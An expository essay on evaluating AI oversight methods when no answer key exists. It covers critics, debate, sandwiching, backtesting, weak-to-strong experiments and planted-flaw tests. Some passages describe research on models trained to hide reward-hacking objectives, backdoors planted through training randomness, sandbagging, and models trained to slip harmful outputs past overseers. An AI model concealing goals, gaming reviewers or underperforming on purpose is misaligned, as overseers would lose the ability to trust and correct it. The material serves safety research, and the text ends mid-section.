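# Evaluating oversight methods when no ground truth exists

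## Judging an overseer when the right answers are unknown

An oversight method is any procedure for judging the quality of an AI system's output. The judge may be a person, a program or both, and the verdict may be a grade, a ranking or simply "flawed" or "sound". The base task is the task whose outputs are being judged, such as writing code or drafting a research proposal. Developers use the verdicts to train models and to stop bad work before anyone relies on it, so a poor oversight method lets errors through and also trains the model to keep making them.

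The simplest oversight method is to have a human rater read an answer and say whether it is good. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, developers collect such ratings and train the model to give answers that raters like. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones.

When raters can't reliably judge an answer on their own, one remedy is to give them a critic, a model that describes what is wrong with the answer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) built one for computer code at OpenAI. Their human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent a median of about fifty minutes per answer, but caught far fewer of the known bugs than the critic did. However, the critic also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers who started from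 the critic's draft caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

Another remedy is debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), one copy of a model defended a true statement about an unfamiliar technology and another copy defended a false one. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words, and the judge then picked a side. Human judges picked correctly 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. Weaker AI judges mostly showed no comparable improvement, and some did worse.

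Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. In an encouraging early experiment, they found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did better than both the assistant alone and the people unaided.

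### A good answer and a good method

All the figures above concern the method of judging answers, which is easy to confuse with the quality of the answers themselves. An overseer has to decide every day whether particular answers are good, but a high score for an answer does not establish that the overseer's way of judging is good.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a hypothetical procedure called OpenTrust, in which the AI system chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. One model tested in the paper chose the correct answer to school mathematics problems more than 90% of the time. An OpenTrust judge would therefore be just as accurate, and would beat many careful judges, even though it provides no oversight and would still believe the model if the model began to lie.

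Their own measure is how much better a model does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. Suppose a judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 after a model argues for it and, in a separate run, gives the false answer a probability of 0.6 after a model argues for that. The score is the difference of the logarithms, ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the score is zero, as it should be. This is a better measure of oversight than the judge's accuracy, but it still requires an answer key, because someone has to know which answer is true to run the experiment.

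### Scoring a method when labels exist

Scoring an oversight method is routine when there is an answer key. For example, a reviewer who has not seen the key might read ten answers, four of which contain an error, and flag the ones that look wrong.

| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers (4) | 3 | 1 |
| Sound answers (6) | 1 | 5 |

The detection rate is the share of flawed answers that the reviewer flags, here 3 out of 4 (75%). The false alarm rate is the share of sound answers that the reviewer flags, here 1 out of 6 (about 17%). Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here 8 out of 10 (80%), counting the 3 flawed answers flagged and the 5 sound answers not flagged.

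Accuracy is the most quoted of the three and the least informative. A reviewer who passes everything without reading it gets 60% on these ten answers. If only one of the ten were flawed, the same lazy reviewer would get 90%. In general, if $p$ is the share of flawed answers, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false alarm rate, then accuracy is $pD + (1-p)(1-F)$, so it moves with the mix of answers even when the reviewer does not change at all. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, avoid plain accuracy for this reason, since it would reward judges who default to one verdict. (They also use "false positive" for a judge who endorses a wrong answer. In the terms used here that is a missed detection, not a false alarm, and papers in this field differ on the point often enough that it is worth checking.)

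An overseer can do well on one of the two rates and poorly on the other. In *EduPanel* (2026), human experts checked an AI judge's verdicts on teaching videos, and some of the verdicts contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct verdicts. They were cautious checkers who often had a reason when they objected, but they missed more than half of the errors. The same rates can also be used for an overseer that watches an AI agent work and can step in. *ReplayRCA* (2026) counts an intervention as a false alarm if the agent would have succeeded without it, and one AI supervisor stepped in on 8 of 25 such runs.

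All of this requires someone to supply the row labels in the table, which are the ground truth, meaning the correct verdict on each answer. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide to checking automated scanners, covers both objective and subjective features. A program or one careful person can label an objective feature, such as whether a piece of data has a valid format. For subjective features, the guide recommends several raters, because they will often disagree, and ideally raters who have not seen the scanner's output. In both cases it assumes that people can produce a usable label if they take enough care, but scalable oversight is meant for tasks where they can't.

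### Three demands on a test task

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, described the resulting bind in a talk. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, wants a task for testing oversight methods to have three properties:

1. It should come from the real world, so that the test measures something people care about.
2. It should be too hard for humans to evaluate directly, so that they actually need the help.
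3. It should have some kind of ground truth, so that the experimenter can see whether the help worked.

It is easy to find tasks with any two of these three properties: being real, being hard for the judge, and having checkable answers. Such tasks usually lack the third. Exam questions with an answer key are real and checkable, but a competent marker needs no help with them. An experimenter can make an easy task artificially hard by hiding information from the judge. Several early debate experiments asked judges multiple-choice questions about short science fiction stories they had not read, which McAleese and colleagues call a toy setting. A large code base written by an AI system is real and hard to judge, but nobody has a complete list of its bugs.

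If humans cannot reliably evaluate a task, they cannot reliably write its answer key either. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) likewise notes that people struggle, by definition, to evaluate performance on the tasks that require scalable oversight. There are partial workarounds, such as sandwiching, in which experimenters test non-experts who have AI help on questions that experts can answer. Each workaround compromises a little, either on how hard the task is for humans to evaluate or on how reliable the answers are.

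To get tasks with known answers, researchers usually give up realism or difficulty. Elasky and colleagues used programming contests and grid puzzles because a program can mark them, and they say it is a hypothesis that their findings carry over to fuzzier tasks. Fuzzy tasks have no crisp criterion of success, and competent judges may disagree on them. People can still judge some of these tasks well. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that people recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to say exactly what makes it one. They worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding how much an experiment shows about a model's behaviour elsewhere. On those tasks, asking more people or asking them to take more care may only reproduce the same mistake.

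The gap between testable tasks and important ones may already have slowed the field. In January 2026 Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that his colleagues had not made much progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although their scalable oversight research had concentrated on them for a good part of 2025. He does not know why, but his best guess is that the fuzzy tasks they have labels for do not benefit from reasoning, so their techniques help little there. If he is right, a method that fails on every fuzzy task researchers can score could still be useful on the rest.

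### Why judging may be easier than doing

The main reason to think an overseer can supervise a system more capable than itself is a principle that Leike states as "evaluation is easier than generation". For example, checking a completed sudoku takes a minute, while solving one takes perhaps half an hour. Most computer scientists believe a formal version of this principle, that P is not equal to NP, which means that for some problems a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but has no quick way to find one.

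*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes this gap to search. Anyone who can check solutions can also produce them by proposing candidates and testing each in turn, so production is harder because of the effort of searching through the candidates. The paper also cautions that when a task has no exact check, the evaluator can only estimate quality, so picking the best-looking candidate raises the expected quality but doesn't guarantee a correct result.

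Leike's fullest case for the principle that evaluating work is easier than producing it is a 2022 essay, *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. He points out that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. His most relevant example is peer review. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes perhaps a thousand hours to write and its four reviews take about twelve hours combined, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on 62.5% of them, and committees can also agree and both be wrong. But the agreement above chance does show that twelve hours of reading picks up some signal.

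Cryptography is the standard counterexample to the principle that checking an answer is easier than producing one. It is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog, but very hard to tell whether a given string of data is an encrypted picture of a dog. Leike also gives the example of handwritten signatures, which are easier to write than to authenticate. When he raised this in his talk, an audience member objected that digital signatures are the opposite, because they are very hard to produce without the secret key but anyone can verify them. So whether the principle holds depends on the specific task and can't be inferred from the field.

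Two of Leike's exceptions to the claim that evaluation is easier than generation matter more for oversight than his example of encrypted dogs. One is work that someone has built to mislead. Someone can plant a hidden backdoor in a model by controlling only the randomness in its training, and a reviewer who did not know this would read the training code and pass it. The other is work that the reviewer cannot safely try out. If code may contain something malicious, the reviewer can't run it to see what happens, and rewriting it from scratch could take less effort than finding the hidden flaw. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) adds another limit. Applying a standard to an answer is evaluation, but writing the standard is generation, so an evaluator who must first list every acceptable answer loses the advantage of having the easier task.

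The principle is still the core of many scalable oversight ideas, as Leike told Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). Critics depend on it most directly. A reviewer who would otherwise have to search a long program for a bug only has to read a few lines to confirm one that a critic has located. Tests that use deliberately added flaws also depend on the principle, because someone has to confirm that each change made the answer worse. But it saves work only on flaws that somebody points out. After confirming a bug on line 40, the reviewer would still have to search the rest of the program to confirm that it has no others.

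### The technical reports

Suppose an AI system writes long technical reports, each with its own data, code and calculations, and a team of reviewers must approve each report before anyone acts on it. A reviewer has two days, but checking everything would take months, and parts of each report lie outside any one reviewer's field. The team can buy a critic that reads a report and lists suspected errors. They want to know whether it would help them find serious errors, meaning those that would change a report's conclusions. Here the base task is writing the reports, and the two oversight methods are reviewers alone and reviewers with the critic.

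Scientific publishing now faces a similar decision. The AI conference AAAI ran a pilot of AI-written reviews for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) analyzed 5,834 survey responses and found that the community preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. This is encouraging for the critic, but the survey doesn't show what share of errors the reviews caught, and readers may like a critique for its fluency more than for what it tells them.

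In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and measured how many were caught by several general-purpose models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. The best system made 512 comments, so several hundred matched no planted error. Some of those may identify real faults in the original papers, and others may be nonsense. Litvak did not measure false alarms, because experts would have had to check the comments one by one.

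False alarms matter to the team because every wrong comment uses up part of the two days, and one that sounds right can lead a reviewer to abandon a correct judgement. *Confirmation bias* (2025) finds that it is not trivial to help people judge the output of a system that is right most of the time but not always. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned trial in which fifty students will each complete a review, then either receive AI feedback or continue unaided for the same length of time. The trial will test whether the feedback helps them detect major issues without causing mistaken objections or harmful changes of mind.

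The team could copy that design, but it could not tell whether the critic helped. Suppose reviewers check ten reports and flag four when working alone and seven with the critic. The three extra reports could contain serious errors that the reviewers would have missed, or they could be sound reports that the critic persuaded them to reject. The team can fill in the table's column totals for flagged and passed reports, but it can't assign any report to a row because it doesn't know which reports are sound.

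## Substitutes for correct labels: outcomes, experts and withheld information

The team that reviews technical reports can't score its reviewers or its critic directly, so it has to measure something else and argue that the result carries over. A proxy is anything measurable that an evaluator uses in place of the ground truth. Every proxy needs a bridging assumption, a claim that must be true for a good score on the proxy to indicate good oversight on the real task.

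Some proxies keep the real task but use a reference label (the verdict that serves as the standard) that may be wrong. For example, the team could have a second group of reviewers grade the same reports. The evaluator then has to make an assumption about the errors in those labels. Other proxies have a trustworthy label but change the task. For example, the team could test the critic on old reports whose errors have since come to light, but the evaluator would have to assume that the two tasks are alike in the ways that matter.

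Suppose an oversight method gives the right verdict with probability $a$, the reference label is wrong with probability $e$, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the measured accuracy is $a(1-e) + (1-a)e$. If $a = 0.9$ and $e = 0.1$, this is 0.82, so the method looks worse than it is. But if the method and the label are wrong about exactly the same reports, they always agree, and the method scores 100%. An evaluator can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether the errors are independent or shared.

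### Waiting for the outcome

In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) calls the most direct substitute outcome-based evaluation. The evaluator runs the code or performs the experiment and observes the result, or, for a forecast, waits for the event. The bridging assumption is that the outcome depends on the quality of the answer and that the evaluator can observe it. This assumption can fail in ways that make an answer look better or worse than it is. A program can pass all its tests and crash on an input nobody tried, and a careful forecast of an 80% chance of rain can precede a dry day.

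OpenAI's bug-finding critic looked less useful when judged by outcomes than by its score on deliberately inserted bugs. Leike, who worked on the project, cautions that the inserted bugs came from the same distribution as those in the critic's training, so it was bound to do well on them. For what he calls the real test, his team sorted model-written programs by whether they passed a set of test cases, then asked people to tell the good programs from the bad ones without running any code. People with the critic's help did better on average, but the difference was small enough to be noise.

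Outcomes are also missing for many of the most important questions. An overseer may have to judge whether an AI agent's planned actions would hurt someone, and nobody should carry out the plan to find out. The technical reports have a further problem, which is that people only act on reports the reviewers approve. If an approved report turns out to be wrong, the team eventually learns that its reviewers missed an error, but it never learns when they reject a sound report.

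### Paying for a better check

A developer can also compare a quick routine check with one that takes too much work to use every day. The review team could pick ten reports, spend three months on each, and treat the results as the labels. It should pick them at random, because if it audits only the reports its reviewers flagged, it will learn how many flags were false but nothing about the errors in the reports that passed.

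The bridging assumption here is that the longer check finds the kinds of error that the routine one misses. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this when AI agents do alignment research. Training pushes the agents towards work that reviewers approve of, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those that people are least likely to catch. The mistakes may also look unlike human ones, and people may be unable to evaluate some of the arguments. If so, three months of work by the same kind of reviewer could miss the same errors as two days. A check that has worked well on reports written by people may also do worse on reports written by an AI system.

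### Sandwiching

An experimenter can also bring in people who know more than the judges, instead of giving the judges more time. This approach is called sandwiching. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues turned it into an experimental design. The experimenter picks a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. Once the participants are convinced they have succeeded, the experts grade the result. The experimenter then changes the oversight method and repeats the process.

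The participants stand in for humanity facing a model that knows more than anyone, and the experts catch mistakes that would otherwise show up only through their consequences. Researchers hope to find methods that work on the first attempt, so that eventually nobody needs the experts. They assume that a method that lets novices supervise a model they can't check will also let experts supervise a future model they can't check.

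In their own experiment, Bowman and colleagues used an answer key in place of live experts, and participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it. One set of questions came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions ranging from high-school to professional level. The other came from QuALITY, which tests comprehension of stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story. The researchers hired five people for each task and had each answer 100 questions with the model's help and 100 without it.

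| Average accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY (timed) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method of asking | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates, no time limit) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Sandwiching researchers hope for gains like these, but each participant saw the correct answer after every question, which never happens in real oversight. The study also left out one participant per task, because those two scored 84% and 89% unaided, well above the model. Sandwiching requires participants who do worse than the model on their own, so the exclusion made sense, but it also made it harder to notice cases where the model's help does nothing.

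Participants were also overconfident. On 84 of the MMLU questions, the group's combined vote reached 99% confidence, the highest the scale allowed, but only 81% of those answers were right. A real overseer has no answer key and has to rely on confidence to decide when to stop checking.

### Deference can look like oversight

In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts of Bowman and colleagues' experiment. They found that on the MMLU questions, participants sent the model an average of 5.6 messages when they ended with the wrong answer and 4.5 when they ended with the right one. Participants did best on questions where they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model. This pattern fits poorly with Bowman and colleagues' view that participants had succeeded partly by cross-examining the model.

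Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have followed a much simpler strategy of answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer on the rest. The transcripts can't show whether they did, because hard questions would lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. But this strategy could account for the whole gain on MMLU without participants checking anything the model says. Suppose a participant knows 43% of the answers and guesses among the four options on the rest. The participant's unaided score is 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25, or about 57%, which is what participants scored. The model also scored about 57% when asked each question plainly. If the participant copies the model instead of guessing, the score becomes 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 75%, which also matches the experiment. The match is partly luck, since the calculation assumes that participants can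 tell exactly which answers they know and that the model is as accurate on the remaining questions as it is overall.

In this example, the participant's advantage over the model is the share of questions the participant can answer correctly, multiplied by the model's error rate on those questions. As models learn what their judges know, that error rate falls towards zero, and so does the advantage.

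The story questions are better evidence of real checking. Participants could not have known the answers beforehand, and the length of the conversation had no clear relation to accuracy. Some asked the model for a quotation and then searched the story for it. This method checks the model against a text it cannot control, so it could still work with a much stronger model.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on questions that participants would rarely be able to answer themselves. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language, and each had two possible answers.

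In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions before and after chatting with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. The researchers chose the questions so that the model answered exactly three of the four correctly. Participants scored 55% before the chat, barely better than chance, and 71% after it, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's answers. The longer version of *Confirmation bias* reports that they were right on 72 of the 192 questions that the model got wrong. In 40 of those cases, they had noticed contradictions in what the model told them or pieced the answer together from several replies. So some participants did oversee the model, but the overall score implies that participants also got wrong about 100 of the 576 questions that the model got right.

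Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made no significant difference to their overall accuracy. It did help on the questions the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

The second experiment gave people more time and better tools. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants read an answer from GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, knowing that its answers were usually but not always right. They then spent about twenty minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

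The list did not help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 itself again 75%. In the first wave of 67 participants, those with the list did significantly worse. In the second wave, which paid $15 for each correct answer, the difference disappeared. The lists may have failed to help partly because they were mediocre. For questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

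More worryingly, participants became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took that as support. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing an AI answer and also averaged 73%, so they did as well as the participants who saw one. Two of the ten beat all 106 participants in the main experiment, but ten people are too few to conclude much.

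Recchia and colleagues tested simple methods on two-option questions, with models from 2023, and they say that their results reveal little about scalable oversight in general. Their work does establish a minimum standard for sandwiching experiments, which is that an oversight method should beat accepting every answer the model gives. That becomes harder to show as models improve. If a model is right 98% of the time, oversight could help on only about two questions in a hundred, and overall accuracy will hardly change whether the judges catch both errors or neither.

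An experimenter could avoid this problem by making the model argue for the wrong answer half the time, as many debate experiments do. The judges would then have plenty of errors to catch, but they would no longer have the well-founded belief that the model is usually right, which is what misled the freelancers.

### Will the experts run out?

Leike's doubts about sandwiching concern the experts. He told Filan that experts are sometimes wrong, but an experimenter who uses their verdicts as labels has to trust them anyway. Alignment research, the field he most wants to automate, has few experts, their time is expensive, and they disagree about a great deal. In his 2024 talk he added that sandwiching can't keep up with AI progress, because at some point there will be no better-informed humans left to consult.

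He also thinks the novices need some knowledge of the field. In a preliminary experiment, his team asked people who could not program to find problems in code with an assistant's help, and the participants didn't know enough to ask the right questions. This limits how wide an experimenter can make the gap between novice and expert, and a narrow gap is a poor stand-in for the gap between a human and a far more capable system.

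Defenders of sandwiching reply that an experimenter can choose from thousands of combinations of a capable novice and a real expert, because people have spent careers on specialised fields that other intelligent people know almost nothing about. This is a good answer to the complaint that experts in any one field are scarce. It also helps in finding suitable novices, since a surgeon and an anaesthetist, for example, share a vocabulary but not a specialty. However, it does not help once a model has overtaken the experts in the fields that matter, and it does not supply labels for questions on which experts disagree.

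### Withholding what the experimenter knows

The better-informed party can be anyone who has seen something the judge has not, even if they are no more knowledgeable in general. In backtesting, this is the experimenter, who tests a method on past events and already knows their outcome. Suppose an office wants AI forecasts of how a political crisis will develop over the next two months, and wants to know whether its analysts can tell good forecasts from bad ones. It can pick a similar past crisis, give the analysts only documents from before a cut-off date, and grade their verdicts against what happened next.

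The bridging assumptions are that the old case is as hard as the new one and that the analyst or model being tested doesn't know the withheld information. But an analyst may remember how a past crisis ended, and a model may have read about it in training. If the model has, its forecasts of that crisis will look better than any it could make about the future.

The review team could also backtest by giving its reviewers old reports with the later corrections removed. But this would test them only on errors that somebody eventually found, and the team has most reason to worry about errors that nobody has found.

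Experimenters can withhold time or tools as well as facts. Leike's team at OpenAI gave people only 45 seconds to judge solutions to school mathematics problems, because the problems would otherwise have been too easy. They found that training a model to write solutions that a small model could check also made the solutions quicker and easier for people to judge. When they trained the model only to get the right answer, people became less accurate at judging its work. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave some of their debating models a calculator that the judge did not have.

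They also warn that such designs can make an oversight method look better than it is. If the judge has not read the story, almost any procedure that passes along some of its contents will beat the judge working alone. The experiment then shows only that information helps, not whether the judge could tell true information from false.

A withheld answer key can also give the wrong impression of how common errors are, because test sets often contain about as many bad answers as good ones and real work rarely does. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) examines methods for drawing out what a model knows without labels. It notes that some of these methods assume an even split, while someone looking for malicious code will find that most available code is harmless. It also warns that real tasks may include questions that are too hard for the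 model to answer.

The share of answers that are flawed strongly affects how often a flag is correct. The reviewer in the earlier worked example flagged 75% of flawed answers and 17% of sound ones. If four answers in ten are flawed, about three in four of the reviewer's flags are correct. If one answer in a hundred is flawed, only about one flag in 23 is correct, even though the reviewer flags flawed and sound answers at the same rates as before.

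### Small models in place of people

Researchers can also replace the human overseer with a small model to supervise a larger one. This is meant to resemble a human supervising a system more capable than any human, with the advantage that the experimenter has the correct answers to the task and can withhold them.

Leike describes how this worked at OpenAI. The researchers trained a small model on half of the correctly labelled data and had it label the other half, mistakes included. They trained a large model on those flawed labels. Finally they compared it with the small model and with a copy of the large model trained on correct labels. If the three accuracies are $W$ for the small model, $S$ for the large model trained on its labels, and $C$ for the large model trained on correct labels, the share of the gap that the large model recovers is

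$$\frac{S - W}{C - W}$$

For example, if the small model scores 60%, the large model trained on flawed labels scores 70%, and the copy trained on correct labels scores 80%, then training on flawed labels has recovered half of the gap.

On a range of standard language tasks, large models did better than their small supervisors, even when the larger model had used about 10,000 times as much computing power in training. But they hardly improved on their supervisors at predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the task Leike cared about most. He reads this as some evidence that training on ordinary human ratings will stop working once models know much more than the raters.

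He cautions that humans differ from small models. One may make random mistakes and the other systematic ones, and a large model trained on these mistakes might correct one kind and copy the other. Bowkis and colleagues raise a related difficulty for any plan that trains an AI system on easy tasks and relies on it to do well on hard ones. Nobody can measure performance on the hard tasks directly, so somebody has to predict how the training will carry over. A small-model experiment can inform that prediction, but only for pairs of tasks that both have answer keys.

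### Building the truth in

An experimenter who creates a fault knows it is there. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, used this idea to test audits, in which investigators look for undesirable aims in a model that appears to behave well. These audits judge a whole model, but the same idea works for a single answer when someone inserts a flaw and records it.

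The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, trained a language model on made-up documents describing 52 invented errors in reward models, which are programs that imitate human ratings and supply the scores in RLHF. One of these errors was a tendency to give recipes higher marks if they contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the language model to exploit 47 of the errors and to avoid admitting it.

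Experimenters who build in the truth themselves still have to check that they built what they intended. Marks and colleagues' model might have learned 47 separate habits rather than a general objective, so they looked at the five errors they had left out of the second stage. The model exploited those more often too, and it even exploited new errors it had only just read about in a news article. They concluded that it had learned to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

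Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to the model and its training data, and all three identified the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not identify it.

This is encouraging for audits with full access, but the planted objective was unusual. A small part of the training data stated the invented facts explicitly, so a team could find them there, while an objective that arose by accident might leave no such trace. But the researchers had also trained the model to conceal its objective, which may have made the audit unrealistically hard. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that four teams are too few to rank the auditing techniques used.

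### Scoring the incentive to tell the truth

Once an experimenter has labels from one of these sources, there is still the question of what to score. The measure that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues prefer to judge accuracy, the one that gives OpenTrust a zero, is called the agent score difference (ASD):

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_{\top} - \log p_{\bot}$$

Here $p_{\top}$ and $p_{\bot}$ are the judge's probabilities for the true and false answers, each measured after a model has argued for that answer. They come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1.

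Suppose one judge ends up 90% sure of whatever answer the model argues for. Another gives the true answer 70% when the model argues for it, and the false answer 30% when the model argues for that. If the model is honest, the first judge looks better because it gives the true answer a higher probability. But its ASD is zero, while the second judge's is ln 0.7 − ln 0.3, or about 0.85. A model trained to persuade the first judge would gain nothing by telling the truth, whereas one trained to persuade the second would gain a lot. ASD is therefore higher for methods that reward honesty, which matters most when developers use the judge's verdicts for training.

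How much the two measures differ depends on the oversight method. When two equally able models debate by presenting their arguments at the same time, the judge reads the same text whichever side the model under test is on. Then $p_{\bot} = 1 - p_{\top}$, and the ASD is another way of expressing how well the judge does. When a single model advises the judge, the two measures can give completely different results.

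In a small trial with 100 school mathematics questions and a weak AI judge, debate did best on a variant of this score. Judges who talked with a single adviser did worse than judges who had no adviser. In debate, the truth also had a larger advantage when the models were more persuasive, which gives some hope that the method will still work as models improve. All of this assumes that a model told to argue for a falsehood behaves much like a model that has chosen to deceive.

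### Testing against the worst case

A developer about to deploy a model needs to know whether its overseers would notice a rare harmful answer, and an average over ordinary answers gives little evidence of that. An oversight method is locally adequate for a particular model in a particular setting if it can recognise the harmful things the model might do there, at least where the model itself knows that they are harmful. This is a modest standard, since a method can be locally adequate for this year's model as a programming assistant but inadequate for the same model as a research adviser, or for next year's model in either role.

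If nobody can recognise a harmful behaviour, nobody can score a test of whether overseers notice when a model does it. Experimenters can instead use a proxy failure, which is a bad behaviour that they can recognise by some other means and that is as hard to get past the overseers as the behaviour they fear. The bridging assumption is that the model could get one behaviour past the overseers if and only if it could get the other past them.

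In the case of the technical reports, the team fears a wrong conclusion about something that nobody has measured. A suitable proxy is a wrong conclusion about something the team has measured but kept secret from the reviewers. The reviewers know equally little in both cases, but in the second the team can later check the conclusion against the measurement.

A separate group then trains a copy of the model to produce the proxy failure while keeping the overseers' approval. The experimenters note the range of scores that the overseers normally give, then look for the worst case, which is the copy that does the most harm while its average score stays in that range. The method passes if this copy is nearly harmless. If it is very harmful, the developers have found a weakness that they can fix before deployment. They can also compare two oversight methods by how much harm each allows at the same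 level of approval.

Sandwiching and worst-case tests can lead to different conclusions about the same method. A sandwiching experiment may go well because the model was honest, in which case the result is little evidence that the overseers would have caught a dishonest one. A worst-case test rules out that explanation. Developers can also repeat it on the model they are about to deploy, which avoids some of the extrapolation from weak models to strong ones. But of the two, only sandwiching can detect improvements that make the model itself more honest.

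Experimenters can detect some proxy failures without knowing the right answer. If two copies of a model can win approval for answers that contradict each other, the overseers have approved at least one wrong answer. If no two copies can do this, the overseers may be reliable, or they may be making the same mistake every time.

Worst-case tests work better for flagrant harm, which is easier to recognise, than for answers that are merely less helpful than they could have been. They also depend on people thinking of the relevant kinds of failure in advance. A copy may fail to get anything past the overseers because it didn't try its hardest, which is known as sandbagging. Training should correct this if the copy succeeds often enough for the training to reward it. But if a model would misbehave only in response to some rare signal that the experimenters don't know about, training may never bring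 the behaviour out, and the overseers will pass the test without having faced it.

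## Making an answer worse on purpose to test who notices

A team that can't tell whether a report is right can still test a reviewer by adding an error to it. Someone changes a number in an important calculation, records the change and why it is a mistake, and gives the report to a reviewer who doesn't know about it. The team still can't tell whether the rest of the report is right, but it can check whether the reviewer finds a flaw that a good reviewer should find.

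In his 2023 talk, Leike described a full trial built on this idea, which he credited to William Saunders, who had worked with him at OpenAI:

1. Take a real question and a real answer to it. Nobody needs to know how good the answer is.
2. Edit the answer to insert a flaw, and record the flaw.
3. Pick the original or the tampered version at random and show an evaluator only that one.
4. Have some evaluators work alone and others with the oversight method, again at random.
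5. Compare how often the two groups detect the inserted flaws.

Leike told his audience that this was the one idea to remember from his talk. The trial largely meets his three requirements for a test task, since the answers can be real and hard and the experimenter still has something to score the verdicts against. Random assignment also gives the two groups equally difficult answers on average.

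The trial works because the experimenter knows where the flaw is and the evaluator doesn't. Whoever checks the verdicts only has to understand one passage well enough to know that the change made it wrong, whereas in sandwiching they have to be an expert in the whole subject. This is why Leike told Filan that the task can be arbitrarily hard. His claim is a little too strong, since somebody still has to understand the passage, but that requirement is much weaker than needing an answer key.

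The test is only valid if evaluators find the flaw by understanding what is wrong with the answer. An audience member at the talk pointed out that an edit may leave traces, such as a change of style, which could reveal the tampering. Leike agreed, and was most worried about using AI systems both to insert the flaws and to help find them, because a model may recognise the kind of mistake models write on request. An experimenter could test for this by adding a third version with a harmless edit of the same size. If evaluators flag that version as often as the flawed one, they are reacting to the editing.

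As in backtesting, a model may also have memorized the original during training. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, avoided this by using only papers published after the training cutoff of every model they tested.

### Why the tampered version is worse

An experimenter who doesn't know how good the original answer was can still argue that the tampered version is worse:

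1. The edit adds a defect to the answer.
2. The defect is real, so it would count against the answer by the standard that applies to the task.
3. Nothing else in the edit makes up for it.
4. Therefore the tampered version is worse than the original, however good or bad the original was.

An edit that someone has checked against these premises is a verified degradation. It makes the answer worse than the original, whether or not the original is good. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) use the same reasoning in *Tampered ML*. They built 1,858 pairs of machine-learning experiment designs, each with a design from a published paper and a copy with one flaw added. They assume only that the copy is less sound in the respect they edited, not that the published design is perfect.

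If an experimenter only wants to count how many inserted flaws people catch, it is enough that each flaw is real and appears in the version the evaluator read. Whether anything else in the altered version compensates for the flaw matters when the evaluator has to rank it against the original, or when a developer trains a model to prefer the original.

### When an edit fails to make things worse

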